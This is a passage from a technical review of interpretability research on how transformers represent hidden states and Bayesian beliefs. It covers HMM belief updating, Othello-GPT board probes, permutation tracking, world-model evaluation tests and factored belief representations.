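The additive rule fails completely on the Random-Random-XOR process. Taken alone, a 1 makes it more likely that the process has just emitted a 1 as its first random bit and less likely that it has just emitted a 0 as that bit. The probabilities of the other three hidden states stay the same. One step later this change disappears, because the second bit is random and the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. In symbols, e(1)T = 0 and e(0)T = 0.

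Every correction except the latest one therefore vanishes, and the sum always gives the next bit a probability of ½. The evidence in RRXOR lies in combinations of tokens, which no sum of separate corrections can capture. A transformer needs an MLP or another attention layer to combine information from the tokens, which may be related to why linear probes fail to find the RRXOR beliefs in any single layer.

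### Averaging evidence about a fixed cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, found a similar division of labor in a different task and tested it with interventions. Their text consists of groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, has the value + or −. Each of the other two, the children, independently has the parent's value with probability p. Each of the three contexts has its own vocabulary and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). A model that has seen only children must infer the parent's value.

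The correct inference is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the parent is + and the probability that it is −. Each + child adds log(p/(1 − p)), and each − child subtracts the same amount. With p = 0.8, one + child makes a + parent 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and two children that disagree leave it at 50%. The parent doesn't change within a group, so earlier children should count as much as later ones.

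Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. In every one, a single attention layer did the relevant computation by roughly averaging the two tokens, with weights that depended only on position. An average gives the direction of the evidence but loses the amount, because the average of "two" and "children" is the same as the average of "one" and "child".

The final layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, restored much of the missing amount. Each token's embedding also contains a component that identifies which of the three variables the token belongs to. These three components sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points in the opposite direction. After two children, the residual stream is shorter, so normalization enlarges everything in it, including the evidence about the parent.

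Mohammadpour and Franke left one context's parent out of each network's training whenever it came after both children. The networks still inferred the parent in the right direction, but their log-odds after two agreeing children fell short of the correct value. The residual stream shrank only 67% as much in these cases as in the contexts with full training.

Adding evidence to the residual stream just after attention shifted the predictions for both the parent and the unseen second child, in nearly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the belief than a change in one prediction would be, because the two predictions depend on the belief in different ways. However, the task is easier than Mess3, since the hidden cause stays fixed and sometimes appears as a visible token.

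### How much depth exact updating needs

A transformer with several layers is not limited to one weighted sum. The exact belief after a context depends on the product of one matrix per token, and the grouping of a product does not matter:

T(a)T(b)T(c)T(d) = (T(a)T(b)) (T(c)T(d))

One layer can multiply neighboring pairs, the next can multiply the results, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of tokens covered, so seven layers are enough for 128 tokens.

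Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) turned this idea into a proof in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*. When the hidden state moves deterministically, a transformer can calculate the beliefs for n tokens with about log₂ n layers and modest numerical precision. When it moves at random, the entries of the product shrink exponentially, so the construction needs a number of bits proportional to n and extra MLP layers to rescale the result.

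Transformers probably need some additional depth as the text gets longer. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers of fixed depth cannot recognize regular languages (the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize) at every length, but transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can. The limit on fixed depth rests on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Hu and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to HMMs, because an HMM can simulate any finite automaton.

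In many HMMs, the influence of old tokens fades, so an observer can estimate the hidden state well without the whole context. In the Mess3 example, the additive rule gives a token ten steps back a weight of only 0.0025. An observer who starts from a fixed guess and uses only the last M tokens soon holds nearly the right belief. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, proved that the error from ignoring older tokens falls exponentially with M under certain conditions, including that every state can produce every token with at least some minimum probability. They also constructed a transformer with M + 1 layers and one head per layer that carries out this calculation. Their guarantee that training finds a good solution applies to a method based on control theory, not to ordinary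 gradient descent.

*Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (Hao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar bound from how well tokens reveal the hidden state. It defines a number γ such that two different beliefs always lead to token distributions at least γ times as far apart as the beliefs themselves. The window required by the proof grows as 1/γ⁴, so halving γ makes the window 16 times as long. A window of this length is sufficient, but a process that forgets its past quickly may need a much shorter one.

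They also trained a 16-layer transformer on a mixture of HMMs. Information about nearby tokens peaked in lower layers, and information about more distant tokens peaked in higher layers. The hidden state became recognizable earlier in the network than the identity of the HMM. This order is compatible with gathering a window of tokens step by step. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state HMM as a finite-window predictor of this kind.

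### What transformers learn in practice

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Hu and colleagues trained transformers with one to seven layers, and single-layer recurrent networks, on five million sequences of 120 tokens from each of several processes. For a randomly chosen HMM, which forgets its past quickly, a transformer of constant depth was enough at every length. For most processes with long memories, each extra layer roughly doubled the length the transformer could handle, in line with the theory. For these long-memory processes, the training data included the correct states or beliefs as labels.

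Every transformer failed to learn one of the processes, even on short sequences. Its tokens move a hidden state around in cycles, but almost all of them are uniformly random, so knowing the state doesn't help predict them. The process only occasionally emits a signal and then a token that reveals the state. A network trained to predict the next token therefore has to maintain a belief about the state for a long time with very little feedback about whether it is correct. The recurrent networks learned even this process at the full length, and they learned faster than the transformers on every task.

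Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, reported nearly the opposite ranking. They drew a new five-state HMM for every sequence and described its matrices in a header. A transformer and Mamba, a newer type of recurrent model whose updates depend on the input, did well, while an LSTM failed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the HMM never changed, so a recurrent network could store the update rule in its weights, whereas in this task the network had to read the rule from the header and apply it.

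Agarwal and colleagues' best transformer had nine layers and was trained on sequences of 20 observations. At that length, its uncertainty differed from the exact value by less than 0.0001 bits on average. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50. Because the error did not jump just past the training length, they conclude that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position.

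The results support a weaker conclusion, because the average error at 30 observations, though still small, was more than 160 times the error at 20. Nine layers also cannot make 50 updates one after another. Randomly drawn five-state HMMs usually forget their past quickly, so a method based on recent tokens could produce the same results. A good fit at the training length reveals little, since a variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations but 1.8 bits at 50.

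### Hierarchical text and induction heads

In the Mess3 networks, attention weights depend only on distance, because a token always has the same meaning. When a token's meaning depends on a hidden variable that differs between documents, distance is not enough, and the network has to find the earlier passages that reveal the variable, wherever they are. An induction head does something similar when it looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token.

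In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) investigated which kinds of text cause such mechanisms to form. They generated text from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that randomly expand symbols into smaller parts. In their grammar, a document expands into sections, then sentences, and finally subjects, verbs and objects. These expansions form a tree, and the hidden state is its unfinished part. For comparison, they generated text from an n-gram model, in which the next token depends only on the last few tokens. They trained a 17-million-parameter transformer on 10 billion tokens of each.

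The network trained on the grammar developed induction heads abruptly after about 6,000 training steps. They worked for repeated contexts of one to ten tokens. Function vectors, which are activations that summarize a task shown by examples in the prompt, appeared at about the same time. Inserting one into a prompt without examples makes the model more likely to give the right answer. The network trained on n-gram text developed neither induction heads nor function vectors.

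Around this stage, distances between activations in the middle layers of the grammar-trained network also began to match distances in the grammar's tree. A linear probe eventually recovered about 90% of the tree's connections from those layers. The shared timing suggests that the mechanisms are related to the hidden structure, but it doesn't show which caused which.

Rohweder and colleagues explain the results this way: if a hidden variable affects distant parts of a text, the best predictor has to form a belief about it from one part and use that belief in another, so it needs a way to retrieve evidence across any distance. They think hierarchy is sufficient to produce these mechanisms but not necessary, since other researchers have found induction heads in transformers trained on Markov chains.

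The comparison does not isolate the effect of hierarchy, though, because the n-gram text also lacks a hidden variable. Once a model has learned the transition probabilities, it gains nothing by looking further back than the last few tokens. The argument about retrieval likewise requires only a variable with long-range effects, whether or not it is part of a tree. A useful control would be text in which each document has its own n-gram probabilities, which would provide a persistent hidden variable without any nesting. If induction heads formed there, that would suggest that persistence rather than hierarchy is the cause.

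The grammar-trained network also showed the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to several components carrying information about the same hidden variable. They assume, without proof, that gradient descent tends to spread this information across a network. If they are right, disabling one component that carries a belief may barely change the output even when the network depends on that belief.

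## Hidden states that the input fixes exactly: game boards, permutations and automata

The list of moves in a board game determines the board, whereas in Mess3 and most of the other processes so far, the tokens leave an observer unsure of the hidden state. Every game starts from the same position, and each move turns a given board into exactly one other. Each row of T(x) therefore has at most one nonzero entry, and each update moves the belief from one corner of the simplex to another. The next token can still be unpredictable, because a player may have several legal moves.

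A machine of this kind with finitely many states is a deterministic finite automaton. The input fixes its state exactly, so the observer doesn't need Bayes' rule to weigh evidence, and the only difficulty is computing the state. The observer has to apply the moves in order, but a transformer usually has fewer layers than there are moves.

### Othello and the search for the board

Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on lists of chess moves. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, which suggested that it was tracking the board, but they did not look for the board in its activations. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked for the board in a model's activations for a simpler game, Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of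 the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A square's color can change many times, depending on the order of the moves.

Their network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received no information about the rules or the shape of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, did so 5% of the time. To rule out memorization, they trained another network without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

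They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. A small nonlinear network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. This suggested that the trained network represented the board, but nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier probes had been trained on the wrong labels. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when each disc was labeled "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of black or white. Either labeling can be derived from the other if one knows whose turn it is. But black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so recovering a disc's color requires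 an exclusive-or of the "mine"/"yours" label and the turn, which no linear map can compute. Some of the network's attention heads also alternated in this way, attending only to one player's moves on each turn.

Both groups tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output changed to a different color for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network cannot have been recalling positions from its training. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10 errors) by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream.

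In 2024, Karvonen applied similar board probes to language models that play chess. In the better-known *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela represents good moves several turns ahead. Leela receives the current board as input, so it has no hidden state to reconstruct, and the result is evidence of planning.

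### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the full set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the full board, so the network does not always compute the board first and then the legal moves from it. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbors may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions correctly in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

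The network may also compute the board itself with a collection of simple rules. A research post from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, jointly determine the contents of the squares. One such rule might be that B4 changes color if a player has just moved to A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player holds C4. The researchers could not exclude a more compact algorithm working alongside these rules. One reader commented that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do, since it has only a few layers to process up to 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear board probe succeeds on a one-layer version of the network, which fits this view because one layer cannot replay a game move by move.

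More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests the claim with a different method and concludes that the evidence for a learned board is now more direct. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow rules, yet describes the network as updating a board and then using it to predict moves. The two views are compatible, since local rules can produce a correct board that later layers use. They have different implications for unusual positions, because a network that relies on local rules might lack one it needs and get the board wrong.

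### Two ways to compose permutations

Othello's complicated rules make it hard to say exactly what each layer should compute. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a task with simpler rules. The input is a list of instructions for rearranging a row of objects, and the hidden state is their current order. With five or more objects, this task is as hard as any in a large class that includes simulating finite automata, because every problem in that class can be rewritten as this one.

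One study trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The training labels gave the correct order of the objects after each rearrangement, so the experiment shows which methods transformers can learn when the training labels give the state. Transformers trained on next-token prediction might learn other methods.

Four swaps of three objects are enough to illustrate the two methods they found:

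| Step | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C |
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C |
| 2 | Swap places 2 and 3 | B C A |
| 3 | Swap places 1 and 3 | A C B |
| 4 | Swap places 1 and 2 | C A B |

The first method is the associative scan, which groups the steps in the same way as the products of belief-update matrices in the previous section. In one layer, position 2 combines instructions 1 and 2 into a single rotation that moves the first object to the end and the others one place to the left. Position 4 combines instructions 3 and 4, which make the same rotation. In the next layer, position 4 combines the two rotations, which take ABC to BCA and then to CAB. Until a position has combined all the instructions from the first up to its own, its activations describe a change of order instead of the order itself.

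The second method first computes parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Four swaps give even parity, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. Parity is easy to compute in a few layers because the order of the instructions doesn't affect it. A scan then finds the remaining information. In the three-object networks, activations near the output represented parity separately from which of three pairs the final order belonged to, with each pair containing an even and an odd order. If the pairs are ABC/BAC, BCA/CBA and CAB/ACB, the scan must identify the third pair, and even parity then selects CAB. The pairs varied between networks, and Li, Guo and Andreas do not specify how the networks combine the pair information from step to step.

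### How the two methods were told apart

Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first instruction of a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first few positions in one layer. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still held the information about the first instruction. The number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer carries information twice as far as the one before. Step-by-step simulation would have produced a steady increase.

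In some networks, the result depended on whether the changed instruction had altered the parity of the sequence. If it had, restoring the early positions in a middle layer recovered part of the answer but left its parity wrong, because the last position had already received the altered parity by that layer.

Probes gave matching results. In the networks that used parity, a linear probe could read it from early layers. Around layer 2, a probe for the full order of three objects gave the right answer a probability of one third, which is what parity alone allows. These networks also had attention heads that attended mainly to the odd instructions. The other networks had no such heads, and parity was linearly readable only in their last layer or not at all. Li, Guo and Andreas note that a network using a given method would have to show that method's patterns, but that other methods could produce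 them too. The evidence against step-by-step simulation is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact version of the scan.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a network learned. Pretrained Pythia models mostly learned the plain scan, Pythia models trained from scratch mostly learned the parity method, and GPT-2 models split about evenly. Networks that were first trained to predict parity reliably learned the parity method.

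The choice affects how well a network handles long sequences. All the networks were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but those that learned the plain scan generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. In the others, the parity of the answer stayed correct at lengths where the answer itself was wrong, so the second stage failed first. Li, Guo and Andreas also trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, and all five learned to handle 25 steps. Only the two that learned the plain scan could then handle 50 steps without further training.

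### Shortcuts and chain of thought

Both methods are what Liu and colleagues had earlier called shortcuts, solutions that reach an automaton's final state in fewer layers than there are steps. Some shortcuts are less reliable than a scan. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites Liu and colleagues' conclusion that transformers find the parity of a string of bits by counting the ones and checking whether the total is even. Such a network fails on totals that did not occur in training.

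A model doesn't need a shortcut if it uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate results before its answer. If it writes the state after every step, the next state depends only on the last one written and one new instruction. The network can then do one step per token, however few layers it has.

Zhang, Du and colleagues trained transformers to do this on three automata with 60 states each. The easiest was addition modulo 60, and the hardest was composing even permutations of five objects. The transformers learned all three and also passed a test that an LSTM failed, in which the training sequences used only some types of instruction and the test sequences mixed all types.

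Most of the computation happened in the last few MLPs. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of previous state and instruction, and 60 of them lead to any given state. Many neurons were active only on the combinations that lead to one particular state, and 90% of those in the last MLP could be assigned to a state this way. Two contexts activated almost the same neurons if they had the same next state, and almost entirely different ones otherwise. Zhang, Du and colleagues conclude that the network has recovered the automaton.

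This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in a chain of thought the next state is also the next token. Any accurate network must give the same prediction for two contexts that lead to the same state, so neurons just before the output should group contexts by next state. The result is similar to finding the belief in the last layer for Mess3. The state is also no longer hidden, since the model can read the previous one in its own text. Replacing the last written state with a wrong one reduced accuracy to 2%. Training on such errors raised it to 90%, apparently because the network learned to recover the correct state from its earlier activations.

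The networks also did not learn a procedure that works at every length. After training on sequences of up to 20 steps, they were 99% accurate at 20 steps, 24% at 24 and 0% at 30. An LSTM was perfectly accurate at all three lengths.

### State in code, and actions that are only partly visible

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation tracking into next-token prediction. Their texts are interactive Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements show some of them. To predict what a print statement will show, a model has to track the rearrangements made since earlier print statements.

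Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands, became less accurate as the gap between print statements grew from one command to four. When the commands were arbitrary rearrangements instead of single swaps, it failed with any gap. Transformers trained from scratch did not learn the task either. These results fit the earlier experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which transformers failed to maintain a state that rarely affected the tokens. They also suggest that the success of Li, Guo and Andreas depended on having a label at every step.

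One linear recurrent network did succeed, and it also worked on sessions longer than those in training. A linear recurrent network updates its memory H by the rule

new H = A(x)H + B(x)

where the matrices A and B depend only on the current input. Swapping two values reverses the sign of the difference between them, so A needs an eigenvalue of −1. The same network with eigenvalues restricted to the range from 0 to 1 failed. In the successful network, a single head had learned to use values near −1, and restricting that head alone destroyed the network's accuracy.

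In these sessions every command is visible, so the belief stays at a corner of the simplex. The text of a real program often doesn't show what happened when it ran. Suppose a program swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. An observer who sees the code but not the number must give each order a probability of ½. If the program then prints one of the variables, the observer's belief returns to a corner.

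Siems, Grazzi and colleagues prove no limit for networks in general, but they show why two natural ways of storing such beliefs fail in a linear recurrent network. The difficulty is the division in Bayes' rule, which is not a linear operation. Postponing it until the end doesn't help in a computer with limited precision, because the numbers may become too small to store. For example, a step might move half the probability of states 2 and 3 into state 1, after which a print statement rules out state 1:

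| | After first reveal | After second reveal | After third reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief | (0, ½, ½) | (0, ½, ½) | (0, ½, ½) |
| Without division | (0, ¼, ¼) | (0, ⅛, ⅛) | (0, 1/16, 1/16) |

The network could instead store a separate probability for each variable being in each place. A reveal can then set an entry to 1, which stops that entry from shrinking. But if the program keeps revealing the same variable, the entries for the other variables still shrink towards zero. This part of the study is purely mathematical. It does not test trained networks or apply to transformers.

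### Testing whether equivalent histories are treated alike

Two sequences of moves that lead to the same Othello board allow the same continuations, so under the rules of the game they belong to the same causal state. A network that tracks the board should treat them alike. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this without looking at activations.

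They first show that a model can predict mostly legal moves without tracking the board. Their example is a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but more than 99% of its predictions are legal because the columns are rarely full. Perfect next-token predictions would guarantee correct longer continuations, but a model whose predictions are only nearly perfect can be wrong about almost everything that distinguishes one state from another.

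The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations from the model after the first. The pair passes only if the model gives every token in those continuations a probability of at least 1% after the second history. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the right continuations after one but not the other.

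Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, some following the shortest paths between the ends of real taxi rides and others random routes. They also tested the two Othello networks of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. The table adds the success of the usual tests (the Othello probe is nonlinear and scored by square):

| Training data | Top prediction is valid | State decoded by a probe | Passes compression test | Distinguishing continuations recovered |
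|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 91% | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The Othello network trained on random games, the basis for most claims about a learned board, passes easily. The others fail despite good results on the usual tests. The random-walk model's compression score was 100% when the test compared only the next turn, but only 50% when it compared whole continuations.

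The compression test is strict because, with 30 continuations of dozens of tokens each, even very rare disagreements can produce a low score. To see whether occasional random errors could explain the failures, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbors. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the failures.

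The championship result needs a different caution because the test treats the rules of Othello as the whole generator, although the players are part of it too. A weak move earlier in the game is evidence about a player's skill, so a good predictor could rightly make different predictions for the same board. It could also give less than 1% probability to a legal move that no expert would make. But this does not explain why the network failed when researchers replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With 10% of moves replaced, only 5% of the championship network's games remained legal, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. Similarly, replacing 1% of the shortest-path taxi model's turns reduced its valid routes from 99% to 69%.

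### What a network reuses on a new task

A network might track the board for one purpose without using it for others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an inductive bias probe. They gave each possible state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked its answers on new inputs. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network's representation is organized around the state, two histories that lead to the same state should usually get the same answer, and histories that lead to different states should often get different ones.

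A transformer pretrained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An untrained transformer scored 0.71. The score for distinguishing different boards was also lower with pretraining, at 0.62 compared with 0.84. On a simpler task, tracking a position along a line of five places, pretraining raised the transformer's score for treating identical positions alike from 0.27 to 0.48, but an LSTM scored 0.78.

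The networks were biased towards legal moves. They were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if both allowed the same next moves. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. RRXOR was designed to test this same distinction between the next-token distribution and the full state. The bias may arise partly because fine-tuning on a new task normally uses the last layer, which needs only information about the next token. But this cannot be the whole explanation if the networks resemble Othello-GPT, in which a nonlinear probe still classified 95% of squares correctly after the last layer.

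The same study trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and the model predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

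### When a decoded state is a world model

Researchers often call a decoded board or location a "world model", but the Manhattan results show why decoding alone cannot support that claim. A probe responds only to some directions in activation space, so it can give the same output for many different activations. Two routes to the same intersection may leave quite different activations, which the probe maps to the same place. Later layers can still respond to the differences and predict different continuations. The probe can therefore decode the correct intersection even if the network never merges the equivalent histories.

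An intervention shows that the decoded directions affect the output, but other traces of the history may affect it too. The compression test largely rules this out for Othello-GPT. There is therefore strong evidence that the network has a world model, if the term means a representation of the board that determines which moves it predicts as legal. The inductive bias results are evidence against a world model in the broader sense of a general-purpose board representation that the network would readily use for any question about the game. A bag of local rules could satisfy both definitions, so neither requires a single compact algorithm.

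For both Manhattan and Othello, networks trained on random sequences learned more coherent states than networks trained on purposeful ones. Random moves reach more states, and reach each by more routes, so the network has more chances to learn which histories lead to the same state. People write text for a purpose, so it is more like a championship game than a random one, and Othello-GPT's near-perfect board may be a poor guide to what language models learn from text.

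## Several hidden variables at once

Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3⁶⁴ conceivable arrangements, and no network could store a separate probability for each. Board probes instead read one square at a time. This loses no information in Othello because the moves determine the contents of every square exactly.

Ordinary text also depends on several conditions at once, such as its topic, its format and the writer's mood, but a reader is usually uncertain about them. If N hidden variables have three states each, there are 3^N combinations. A joint belief over all of them takes 3^N − 1 numbers, since the last probability follows from the rest. A separate belief about each variable takes two numbers, or 2N in total:

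| Three-state variables | Numbers in a joint belief | Numbers in separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,400 | 40 |

A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions is too small to linearly represent an arbitrary joint belief over ten such variables, but it could easily represent ten separate beliefs, one for each variable.

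The joint count grows this fast only when the variables run at the same time. If each document comes from just one of five three-state generators, there are 15 possible hidden states, and a belief over them takes 14 numbers. Ray, Riechers and Shai study such mixtures in *The geometry of nonergodic composition* and find that the part of a transformer's activations belonging to each generator grows and shrinks with the evidence for that generator.

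### When separate beliefs are enough

Suppose two hidden variables have two states each, and an observer's beliefs about them are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the probability of each combination is a product:

| | Second variable in state 1 | Second variable in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First variable in state 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| First variable in state 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

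A joint belief over two binary variables normally takes three numbers to specify, but two are enough for (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14). In a two-by-two table, the top row adds up to 0.8 and the left column to 0.3. The separate beliefs are therefore (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and multiplying them gives all four entries.

The operation that multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another is the tensor product, written ⊗. It works for matrices too. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, use it to define when a generator has separable parts, or factors. The factors are conditionally independent if the matrix for every token is a tensor product of one matrix per factor. With two factors,

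T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x)

The probability of emitting x while the first factor moves from i to j and the second from k to l is T₁(x)[i,j] × T₂(x)[k,l].

If the observer's belief is a product b ⊗ c before the token, it is still a product afterwards, because

(b ⊗ c)(T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x)) = bT₁(x) ⊗ cT₂(x)

The entries on the right add up to the sum of the entries of bT₁(x) times the sum of the entries of cT₂(x). Dividing by that total therefore normalizes bT₁(x) and cT₂(x) separately, so each factor is updated by the usual Bayesian formula with its own matrix.

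For example, suppose neither variable changes state, and the next token is four times as likely when the first variable is in state 2 as when it is in state 1, regardless of the second variable's state. The joint belief becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.15, 0.35), which is the product of (0.5, 0.5) for the first variable and the unchanged (0.3, 0.7) for the second.

The factors may still influence one another. For example, two processes might each produce a hidden bit, while the observer sees a single letter: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. The second process's transition probabilities could depend on the first one's bit. Since the letter reveals both bits, the observer knows which probabilities applied and can still update the two beliefs separately. However, the starting belief may not be a product of separate beliefs about each process, because the stationary distribution of such a chain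 can be correlated. According to Shai and colleagues, later updates generally bring the belief closer to a product.

### What separate beliefs leave out

The joint belief (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2) has the same row and column totals as the earlier example, so the separate beliefs are again (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). But now the first variable can't be in state 2 while the second is in state 1. If a later token shows that the second variable is in state 1, this observer knows that the first is in state 1 as well. In the earlier example, the same token would have left the probability that the first is in state 1 at 0.8. An observer who stored only the two separate beliefs couldn't tell these cases apart.

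Joint beliefs about two binary variables form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each of the four combinations of values. Those in which the variables are independent form a curved surface inside it. Separate beliefs about the two variables form a flat square, with one axis per variable. Summing the rows and columns of the joint probability table maps the tetrahedron linearly to the square. Different points on the curved surface map to different points in the square, but across the whole tetrahedron, many joint beliefs can map to the same point.

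Text can easily make a reader's beliefs about two hidden variables correlated. A curt message may come from an angry writer or from someone typing on a phone, so it should make the reader consider both more likely. If the reader then learns that the writer was on a phone, anger becomes less likely again, even without new direct evidence about the writer's mood. Separate probabilities for anger and phone use don't contain the information needed for that correction.

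### Five processes in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues tested which kind of belief transformers learn. They ran five processes in parallel, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, whose state is a point in a disc. At each step, each Mess3 process emitted one of three sub-tokens and each Bloch Walk one of four. The researchers then replaced each combination of five sub-tokens with a single number. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, so the network saw a start-of-sequence marker followed by numbers from 0 to 431. In one possible numbering, token 200 stands for the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1, but nothing in the input indicates this.

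The state of each of the five processes has two free coordinates, so a joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and it read sequences of eight tokens.

A linear regression recovered the expected shape of all five factors from the trained network's activations. A probe would find these shapes under either hypothesis, because each separate belief is a linear function of the joint belief. But the hypotheses predict different numbers of dimensions. Shai and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. By this measure, the exact joint beliefs need 135 directions and the factored beliefs need 10. The count for the network started at about 100, dropped below 10 early in training, and then leveled off at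 11.

The main network was too narrow to hold the full joint representation, so it could not have learned one. Networks with 480 dimensions, about twice as many as the joint representation requires, are a better test. They also ended up using close to the number of dimensions that a factored representation requires, as did networks trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

### Are the subspaces orthogonal?

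If each factor's directions are at right angles to the other factors' directions, changing the belief about one factor doesn't change the beliefs about the others. To find the directions for one factor, Shai and colleagues varied only that factor's sub-tokens and held the other four sequences fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each setting of those four sequences and looked for the main directions in what remained.

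After training, the five factors needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together. In the untrained network, the separate counts added up to far more than the combined count, so the factors shared most of their directions. The dimensions beyond ten probably come mainly from the two Bloch Walk factors, which needed up to four each.

Matching counts would show that the subspaces share no directions, but not that they are orthogonal, since two different lines can meet at a small angle. A second measure therefore uses the angles between subspaces. For all ten pairs of factors, the overlap between the planes spanned by each factor's two leading directions fell markedly during training. Two random planes in a 120-dimensional space would be nearly orthogonal, but the planes in the untrained network overlapped substantially, so the drop came from training.

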